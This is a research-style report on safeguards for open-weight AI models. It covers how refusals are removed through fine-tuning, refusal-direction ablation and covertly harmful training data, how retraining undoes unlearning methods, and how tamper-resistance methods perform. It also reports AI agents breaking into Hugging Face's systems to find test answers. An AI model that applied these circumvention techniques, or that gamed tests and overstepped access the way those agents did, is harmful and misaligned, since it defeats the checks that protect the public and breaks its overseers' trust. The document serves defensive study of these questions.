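Rivals would catch up eventually even if nobody stole or copied anything. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. By that estimate, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in some skills than in others, and they may manage some tasks only occasionally. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model did so in six or seven. An attacker may still succeed with the weaker model by running it repeatedly.

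Once an open-weight model can do a dangerous task, the safeguards on closed models prevent much less of the misuse. An example with invented percentages shows the effect. A classifier covers every user and blocks 95% of attempts at the task. While no open-weight model can do the task, perhaps 5% of blocked users find another way, so the classifier prevents 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the misuse. If an open-weight model then learns to do the task and 70% of blocked users switch to it, the classifier prevents only 0.95 × 0.3, or about 29%, even though it still blocks 95% of attempts. Nobody has measured how many blocked users switch.

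Some offenders already combine models hosted by a developer with models that run locally. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write surveillance software for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on a locally installed model. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and acknowledges that the ban did not affect the system.

A delay of several months is still valuable if defenders can use it. Before attackers have an equally good model, software companies can fix many of the flaws that Mythos finds. The same delay helps less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine and giving it to a population usually takes much longer than patching a program.

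### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Customers who fine-tune a closed-weight model upload their own training examples, so they have some influence over the weights even though the weights stay on the developer's servers.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The resulting version complied with almost any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals somewhat, so a customer could damage them by accident.

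When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the developer can check the training examples, test the resulting model and monitor its use. OpenAI was screening training examples in 2023, and when it opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o in 2024, it said it ran automated safety tests on the fine-tuned models and monitored their use. These checks can fail. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), by Halawi and colleagues, describes a set of training examples that each looked harmless but together taught GPT-4 to answer disguised harmful requests. The model answered them 99% of the time, and neither inspecting the examples nor safety-testing the finished model revealed the problem.

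A developer that discovers such a version can still delete it, close the customer's account and look for the same pattern among other customers.

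## Refusal training in a downloadable model: Kimi K3

A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards in its weights, which for most open-weight models are mainly refusal training. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, had little refusal training against hacking, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in government tests. Other open-weight models refuse more, but people have posted thousands of modified versions that don't.

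### Eleven days in July

The Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At first the model ran only on servers that Moonshot controlled or approved. The company published the weights on 27 July, which let anyone download, modify and fine-tune them, as Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

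Four days before Kimi K3's weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint evaluation of the model's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, reached 11. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to the trade publication TechInformed, so step 17 is probably less than half of the work.

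Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directs it and gives it a way into the network. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and was built with a route to the end of the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

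Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack the network or write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, but a hacker using the public version of one would have to get past its classifiers. The scores therefore understate how useful Kimi K3 is to a hacker compared with the public American models. CAISI (2026) had already found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, also allowed help with exploits.

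This makes Kimi K3 a poor test of whether refusals survive a model's publication. It had few refusals to remove on hacking, and the assessment did not cover biology.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a person who wants dangerous answers only has to stop the model from refusing. Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

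Developers can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

Tests on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August, give a better idea of how much refusals achieve. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu had added several layers of protection, including screening risky requests and training the model to reject malicious tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. When the researchers removed GLM-5.3's restrictions entirely, it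 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but OpenAI got a similar result when it attacked its own open-weight model, reducing refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without damaging the model's general abilities.

In the formula for the share of misuse prevented, the effect of GLM-5.3's refusals while attached was at most 36% against a user who knew those techniques. Coverage is also weak, because a user who downloads a modified copy never faces the refusals.

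Refusals still have some use because many people run a model without modifying it, and an angry or curious user may give up after a refusal.

### Modified models on Hugging Face

Removing refusals used to take time and expertise, but recent methods have made it much easier. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models tagged as modified by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with that tag or one of two equivalent tags.

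These counts are of files, so they are a poor guide to how many people use them. Several files may be versions of one original, many are probably too weak to help with anything dangerous, and uploaders choose the tags themselves. Some modifications are also incomplete. The uploader of one altered version of GLM-5.3 claims it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't obviously break these rules, since somebody may have removed the refusals in order to write violent fiction or test a company's defences. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could do the work themselves, but that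 offering the finished model to everybody is different.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed that model but left up others with similar descriptions. In November the site was still hosting many of them, and one uploader was already advertising an unrestricted version of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

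Earlier removals of image models had mixed results. In 2025 Civitai, another hosting site, banned models made to imitate real people after payment companies pressured it. Users organised an archive and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when reporters then sent Hugging Face a list of such models, it removed some and left several up.

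### Documented and feared misuse

People already misuse open-weight models repeatedly and on a large scale, and the best-documented misuse is sexual abuse with image generators. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) monitored requests to image tools on Hugging Face, including some that the investigators had set up. It found that 73% of the requests were sexual, and that 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. It also found that 6.7% targeted a minor. The tools may not have fulfilled all of these requests, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

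There is much less evidence for catastrophic hacking with open-weight models. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is a fair point against the more alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

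Hugging Face itself had this problem in July, when a swarm of AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company didn't know whether the agents ran on a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), they were OpenAI models looking for the answers to tests that OpenAI staff were giving them. The intrusion therefore involved neither a modified open-weight model nor a human criminal.

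Terrorist misuse is also hard to measure, because no company sees what people ask a model on a private machine. The lack of records makes the fear reasonable, but it also means a low count of known cases doesn't show how common the misuse is. The figures on sexual images aren't evidence about bombs or viruses, because making an image takes one request, whereas an attack also takes materials, skill and time.

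### What defenders gain

The July intrusion is also a good argument for open-weight models. To work out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 logged events containing real attack commands. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. No stolen passwords or attack data had to leave its systems. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

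Zhipu argues more broadly that advanced defensive tools should also be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to partners selected by a closed-model company. Anthropic's researchers also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. How the benefits compare with the harm depends partly on how quickly defenders fix flaws. A bank with a security department can fix a flaw soon after a model finds it, while a small hospital running old software may leave it open for months.

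### Size and hosting companies

Kimi K3 is too big to run on almost any home computer. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Downloading it at 100 megabits per second would take about 35 hours, which is tolerable. Running it is harder, because the weights would nearly fill the memory of twenty data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Most people who want to use the full model therefore have to rent the hardware or send their requests to a company that runs it. Such a company has many of the same powers as a closed-model developer, and it can refuse to run modified versions. Moonshot also has some influence over these companies. According to TechInformed, the model's licence requires certain businesses that offer it as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Organisations that use the model only internally are exempt.

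Companies that host the model can prevent some misuse, but not all of it. Someone who has already decided to break into a hospital's network is unlikely to obey the licence. A customer who rents bare machines may also reveal little about what runs on them. And an attacker needs only one host that is careless or based in a country that tolerates such use.

Size is not a lasting barrier either. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. Stored with the same number of bits per parameter, it would take up around 180 gigabytes and fit on three of those chips. Yet it is much better at hacking. Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target in any of the institutes' 41 browser tests, while GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's browser tests, though the two sets of tests may not be strictly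 comparable. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 attempts in Anthropic's tests, and GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too risky for general sale.

### Testing the worst case before release

If refusals won't last, a developer can assume that users will remove them and ask how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with expert staff, specialised training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a similar model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI removed the larger model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

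The danger threshold was OpenAI's "High" level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3, then one of its best closed models, to be below that level in both subjects. The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and about the same on average in tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. The altered gpt-oss answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

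Hacking ability barely improved. No version of gpt-oss could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints, and neither could o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many tries when searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention by doing so on a live system.

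OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing open-weight models, and this contributed to its decision to publish the model. The comparison may have overstated gpt-oss's relative danger, because the researchers did not give rival models the same dangerous training. But they acknowledge that their data sets were small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker could make the model more dangerous than they did. The outside biology tests are especially useful because OpenAI was judging its own product.

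The method improves on counting refusals because it measures the model that a serious attacker would have, and does so while the developer can still keep the weights private. But it isn't widely used. Casper and colleagues looked at reports on ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found tests of this kind only for gpt-oss, though other developers may have run them without reporting them.

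Zhipu took more care than usual in releasing GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. The delay gave those partners a head start, but any work Zhipu did on refusals during those two weeks protected only unaltered copies of the model.

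A worst-case test would also be harder to pass now. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simulated network without hints. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete one with no special training by an attacker. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level. The test prevents misuse only if a developer withholds a model that fails it. OpenAI judged the risk from gpt-oss small enough to release the model, so that case doesn't show what a developer would do after a bad result.

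## Unlearning: removing hazardous knowledge after training

If unlearning works, a user who removes a model's refusals will find little hazardous knowledge left in it. Most methods so far have hidden the knowledge without removing it. In one set of tests, retraining on fewer than 200 quiz questions restored a model's scores on dangerous biology after unlearning had apparently removed that knowledge. Several methods from 2026 have done better, though mostly in tests run by their own inventors.

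### How RMU scrambles a subject

The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues published in 2024 together with WMDP-Bio. When a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. RMU retrains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless hidden states at one chosen layer, while other text produces the same ones as before. The later layers then receive no useful information when the text is about a dangerous virus.

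Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. The RMU loss has two parts, which Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write in essentially this form:

loss = average over hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

- t is a token.
- h(t) is its hidden state at the chosen layer in the model being edited.
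- h₀(t) is its hidden state at the same layer in the original model.
- u is a random direction of length 1, which the developer picks once and then keeps.
- c sets how far along that direction the hazardous hidden states should go.
- α sets how much weight the developer gives to leaving ordinary text alone.
- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two hidden states.

This example uses hidden states of two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in a hazardous text has the hidden state (3, 4), which is 3 and 4 short of the target, so it adds 3² + 4² = 25 to the loss. A token in a cookery text has drifted from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), a squared distance of 0.01. If α is 100, this adds 1, for a total of 26. Training lowers the total by moving the hazardous hidden state towards (6, 8) and the cookery one back towards (2, 1).

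RMU can work well as long as nobody tries to undo it. Jin and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the model's WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, stayed at 82.4%. The results depend heavily on the model and the settings. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, an older 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The biology score fell almost to the level of random guessing, but the MMLU score also dropped, from 65% to 46%.

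Li and colleagues presented unlearning mainly as a safeguard for closed-weight models. The developer would apply it after any fine-tuning by a customer and before deploying the model, so even a jailbroken model would lack the knowledge. Vetted virologists and security researchers could still use the unedited version. Users of a closed-weight model, unlike people who download the weights, cannot retrain it after unlearning. They can still try adversarial prompts, but Li and colleagues reported that these failed to recover the knowledge.

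### What counts as removal

In simplified notation, the test that Proud and Fram set for a safeguard has two conditions:

damage to wanted skills ≤ ε

highest score on the removed skill, over all attacks within budget B and all question formats ≤ τ

Here ε is the most damage the developer will accept, and τ is the highest score at which the skill is still harmless. The score must also come from the model in the form people will run.

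Resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. Proud and Fram trained some models to keep refusing even when an attacker edits out the internal direction that produces refusals. Under that attack, the models refused 89% to almost 100% of the time. But eight steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest amount the researchers tried, removed most of the refusals from every model.

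Developers can also misjudge how much unlearning damages the skills they want a model to keep. General exams such as MMLU consist mostly of questions far from the removed subject. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model can therefore lose a lot of safe knowledge close to the hazardous material while its overall score stays high. A vaccine researcher would notice this loss long before it showed up in the exam score.

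An unlearning method can also appear to resist retraining because it has damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes retraining 11 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B to see how much hazardous knowledge each would regain. Some regained very little, but only because the editing had already ruined their general behaviour. The RMU version still worked normally, and it regained 27 percentage points, averaged over the biology and hacking parts of the WMDP test.

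### Thirty steps of retraining

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures on how little retraining it takes to undo unlearning, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They took edited versions of Llama that other researchers had published, fine-tuned each on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on 255 others. They stopped training once the model scored above 60%.

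In each training step the model reads a small batch of examples, six questions in this case, and the computer then adjusts all the weights slightly. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a common choice, the averages over three runs were:

| Version of the model | Score before | Score after | Steps | Questions read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama | 48% | 63% | 20 | 120 |
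| ELM | 20% | 62% | 23 | about 140 |
| RMU | 26% | 63% | 30 | 180 |
| TAR | 29% | 64% | 66 | about 400 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 62% | 70 | about 420 |

ELM and GradDiff are other unlearning methods, and TAR is a method designed to resist this kind of retraining. The scores after training are similar because the researchers stopped each run soon after it passed 60%, so the number of steps is the useful comparison. The attacker needed ten more steps, or 60 more questions, with RMU than with the unedited model.

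This takes very little effort. If a question with its answers runs to about 100 tokens, 180 of them come to about 18,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used more than 10,000 times as many tokens to attack their own safeguards. The attacker also doesn't have to write the questions, because the test is public.

The unedited model also gained 15 points. It had lost no knowledge, so the training must have taught it something new, either biology or a test-taking trick such as choosing the longest answer. Some of the rise in the other rows probably has the same cause, so the table may exaggerate how much hazardous knowledge came back. The results are still evidence against the unlearning methods, because a model that had really lost its knowledge of biology should have taken much longer to catch up with one that hadn't.

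The choice of learning rate can make a weak method look strong. At a rate ten times lower, RMU reached only 56% after 510 steps, and TAR rose only from 29% to 31%. A developer who tested only that rate would have concluded that TAR resists retraining. An attacker can try several rates and keep the one that works. Rosati and colleagues have their own method to promote, but they also reported that RepNoise, which Rosati and others published in 2024, failed after 30 steps, as RMU did.

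### Reflection's tests on harmless skills

Multiple-choice scores leave some doubt about what a model can do. Proud and Fram avoided this problem by removing harmless knowledge and skills from models, such as facts about capitals or the ability to program in Perl, so they could check the answers directly and publish everything. They found four ways unlearning failed in open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters.

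A model trained to refuse a question can still recognize the right answer. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a small Qwen model to refuse certain geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if somebody removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as the one about the capital of Canada. The researchers then had a much weaker model suggest candidate answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the edited models to say yes or no to each. When the candidates included the true answer, the edited models gave it the strongest yes 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

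The trick gained an attacker nothing on facts this easy, because the weaker model's top suggestion was right slightly more often over all 159 questions than the edited models' choices. But the knowledge had clearly survived in the edited models, and with harder material a person might well have a list of possible answers from textbooks and lack only the expertise to choose among them.

These two copies had learned to refuse and mislead rather than unlearn, but RMU did no better. After the deepest RMU edits, the models ranked the correct completion of a geography sentence first only about half the time, yet the yes-or-no questions still revealed every true answer. All 24 RMU versions in this experiment also damaged other abilities more than the researchers allowed, so they failed both conditions.

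**Skills collapse suddenly or come straight back.** For Perl, the researchers ran the programs the model wrote and counted how many worked. The original model solved about 94% of the problems. In one closely watched run, where RMU edited all 36 layers, the share fell slowly to 46% over 367 training steps, then dropped to 11% within the next six.

A developer wants to stop editing when the dangerous skill is gone and neighbouring skills are still intact, but a drop like this leaves almost no room to do so. When Proud and Fram tried to stop such runs at the right moment, three of five damaged the model's ability in Bash, another programming language, before Perl had fallen far enough. Adding Bash to the material that RMU was supposed to protect didn't help, as all five new runs still damaged Bash first.

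Editing a single layer did less damage to other skills. Performance on Perl fell smoothly, and in all five runs the model reached a point where it had lost about half of that performance or more and still had its other skills. But after training on eight examples of Perl, which a programmer could write in an afternoon, all five models regained at least half of what they had lost.

**Rounding erases small edits.** Developers usually train models with 32-bit numbers but publish the weights as 16-bit numbers, which take half the space and are less precise. Near a weight of 0.0123, for instance, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.00006 apart. If an edit changes that weight by 0.00001, it rounds back to the old value when the file is saved. A change of 0.0001 survives. In general, rounding erases an edit smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight.

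In early runs with two other unlearning methods, the model in training became much less likely to produce correct Perl, but the drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies. A developer who tested only the training version would have greatly overestimated the effect of unlearning on the published model. The saved copies were also run with less precise arithmetic, which may explain part of the difference.

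Rounding can spoil an attack in the same way. When attackers used eight examples and a very low learning rate, rounding to 16-bit numbers erased 82% of the Perl ability they had recovered. At ten times that learning rate they kept nearly all of it, so rounding doesn't protect against attackers who raise the rate.

If a skill sat in a few identifiable weights, a developer could delete those weights and leave everything else alone. Proud and Fram tried four methods of locating knowledge inside a model, and none clearly beat editing without locating it first. The most promising method lowered accuracy on facts about film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage other film facts. Another produced edits that resisted retraining, but so did several edits to randomly chosen parts of the model.

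The study has limits. Perl has a lot in common with other programming languages, so it may be harder to remove without damaging related knowledge than some weapons knowledge, though hazardous and medical virology also overlap heavily. The evidence for the sudden collapse comes from one run, and the researchers picked the stopping points for the single-layer edits after seeing the results. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger and may behave differently. Many of the methods came from work on privacy, where nobody expected a determined attacker. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning cannot, on its own, justify releasing a dangerous model's weights today, which seems right for the methods they tested, but they did not test the three newer methods that look strongest.

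### Editing where the attacker doesn't

Two of these newer methods are based on the same explanation of why ordinary unlearning works poorly. Hazardous and ordinary text produce mostly the same activity inside a model. For example, a sentence about growing a dangerous virus activates the same broad patterns for "virus", "RNA" and even "the" as a page from a school textbook. Ordinary unlearning changes these shared patterns most because they are the most prominent. The change damages the model's knowledge of harmless biology and is easy to reverse, because retraining on related text strengthens the same patterns again.

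*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) compares how unlearning and an attacker's retraining change the weights in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It ranks directions by how much the model's hidden activity varies along them across hazardous text, and looks at the top 50. Retraining put 34% of its measured weight change into those directions, and the usual unlearning methods put in 33% to 41%. The paper's own method, also called RepSelect, puts in only about 6%. It calculates the weight change that would most worsen the model's performance on the hazardous material, shrinks the parts of that change along the prominent directions, and applies the rest. The remaining directions correspond to much more specific content, such as the name of a particular virus strain.

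The researchers then retrained the edited models on 282 hazardous statements, ten times over, and measured how much probability the models gave to each token of the correct answers to other questions:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Before retraining | Highest during retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO, the best of the older methods | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

These figures are much lower than multiple-choice scores because the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing it. Sondej and colleagues also tried prompts with worked examples, rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits, retraining on harmless biology, and two attacks designed specifically against RepSelect. None recovered more knowledge than plain retraining did. The model's MMLU score barely changed.

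The stopping rule in this comparison favours RepSelect. Every method had to stop once it had disturbed ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and by then NPO had removed hardly anything, even before the attack. The older methods could remove more with a looser limit, but Sondej and colleagues found that none of them got below 11% after retraining at any limit they tried. RepSelect got down to 0.5% at the loosest limit, although by then the model had also lost a good deal of general ability.

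The method of Xiao and colleagues, minor component unlearning, leaves the prominent directions out of the loss itself, so that training has less reason to change them. They also offer a simplified theory of why this should help. If an attacker retrains for T steps, the share of the edit that comes undone along a given direction is roughly

1 − e^(−k·v·T)

where v is how much the hidden activity varies along that direction and k is a constant. Suppose k·v is 0.1 for a prominent direction. After 30 steps, 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, of the edit is gone. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the attacker has undone only 3%.

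By this formula, the attacker could still undo 95% of the edit with 3,000 steps, which is a hundred times the effort but something one person could easily manage. Xiao and colleagues argue that the extra steps wouldn't help, because different examples push the weights different ways along the minor directions and their effects largely cancel out. Both arguments rest on a simplified model of training, so the experiments matter more.

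In those experiments, the attacker retrained on 80% of the facts and the researchers tested the model on the other 20%, having removed duplicates. This is a better test than most, since learning the first group of facts shouldn't teach the model the second. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64% on WMDP-Bio before any editing. The results for some of the edited versions were:

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
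|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with minor components | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The score in the bottom row stays close to guessing even after the attack, and MMLU fell by less than a point. But most of the improvement comes from CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that also keeps the edit away from the prominent directions. Using minor components with RMU alone helped little. Xiao and colleagues focused on retraining and acknowledge that jailbreaks or rounding might still restore the knowledge.

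### Experts that a developer can delete

Jin and colleagues instead gathered the hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that the developer can delete. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time.

The method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer. They start as copies of the existing experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Training then continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and the model processes ordinary text without them. Meanwhile, the router learns to send hazardous tokens to the new experts. After training, the developer deletes these experts, cleans up the remaining model with a light round of RMU and publishes the result.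 The developer can keep the complete version for approved users, much as Anthropic offers Mythos to its vetted partners.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material taken out. They did this in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned the complete model and deleted the new experts afterwards, which only the developer can do. In the other, they fine-tuned a model from which they had already deleted the experts, which is closer to what somebody who downloads it would do. The WMDP-Bio scores were:

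| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Deleted, then cleaned up with RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned complete, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Deleted and cleaned up, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

The headline result is for models that the developer fine-tunes before deleting the experts. Qwen3.5 ended at 42.8%, whereas a version with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3% under the same fine-tuning. The bottom row matters more for an open-weight model. It shows that harmless fine-tuning took Qwen3.5 back to 63.0%, almost exactly where it had been before the RMU clean-up, and the same happened with Intern-S2. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning undid the clean-up but could not restore the deleted experts. If so, deletion lasts better than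 RMU but removes only about 20 of the original 83 points.

Deletion also damages more harmless knowledge than RMU does. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU after RMU alone and 68.2% after the full REX treatment, while its scores on other subjects fell by only about a point. This suggests that REX does remove biology knowledge, including knowledge that medical students need.

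Jin and colleagues measured what happens when people fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes, with biology deliberately left out, so none of the fine-tuning in these comparisons was an attack. Someone trying to recover the hazardous knowledge would train on biology and presumably do better than 63%.

### Few outside checks

Outsiders have tested the older methods thoroughly. Rosati and colleagues, for example, attacked models that other teams had trained and published, but they left out CIR because its inventors hadn't published a model. Xiao and colleagues, who are not connected with those inventors, have since run CIR themselves and found that it does make retraining harder. This is the closest any of the newer work has come to independent confirmation, but Xiao's team was building on CIR.

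No outside team appears to have published a replication of RepSelect, minor component unlearning or REX, partly because the methods are so new. Xiao and colleagues released minor component unlearning in May 2026, RepSelect followed in June and REX in October. The lack of outside testing still matters, because inventors tend to stop looking for attacks once their method has survived the obvious ones. Earlier methods also looked robust until other researchers tried attacks with a higher learning rate.

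The attacks have also been small. Retraining with ten passes over 282 short statements uses perhaps 100,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many tokens to attack their models trained on filtered data. Nobody has attacked the newer methods on that scale, so their results show that recovering the removed knowledge takes more than a few hundred quiz questions, but not how much more.

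## Training a model to resist retraining

Most unlearning methods fail because a little fine-tuning brings the removed knowledge back. Some researchers have therefore tried to prepare the weights so that harmful fine-tuning takes far longer or ruins the model. The best-known method, TAR, protects a model against many attacks but not against some that an attacker could easily choose. SpecDef, a method from 2026, withstands ordinary fine-tuning much better, but the paper that introduced it also proves that a skilled attacker can undo it with moderate effort.

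Training a model to resist retraining aims to keep the model useful while making harmful fine-tuning slow or fruitless. Fine-tuning is slow if it takes thousands of training steps, instead of the 30 that undid RMU, and fruitless if the model breaks down before it learns anything dangerous. Researchers usually count a breakdown as a success for the defence, although the attacker still has the original file and can try again with other settings.

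### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. Then, in each of 750 rounds, the developer fine-tunes copies of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, measures the result, and adjusts the original model so that the same attacks would be less effective.

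In simplified notation, training lowers this loss:

loss = λ × average over rehearsed attacks of R(attacked copy) + K(original model)

R is low if the attacked copy still performs poorly on the hazardous subject, and K is low if the original model handles ordinary text as before. λ controls the balance between the two, and Tamirisa and colleagues set it to 4 for biology.

The definition of R mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attack then quickly recovered. They got better results by training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token. The rehearsed attacks then eventually failed throughout.

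They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long:

| Version | WMDP-Bio before attacks | WMDP-Bio after attacks (average) | MMLU without biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

In biology, TAR resisted retraining far better than any earlier method had, but the model lost nearly 13 points on unrelated subjects. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, a model with ordinary refusal training complied with 72.5% of harmful requests and the TAR version with 63.9%.

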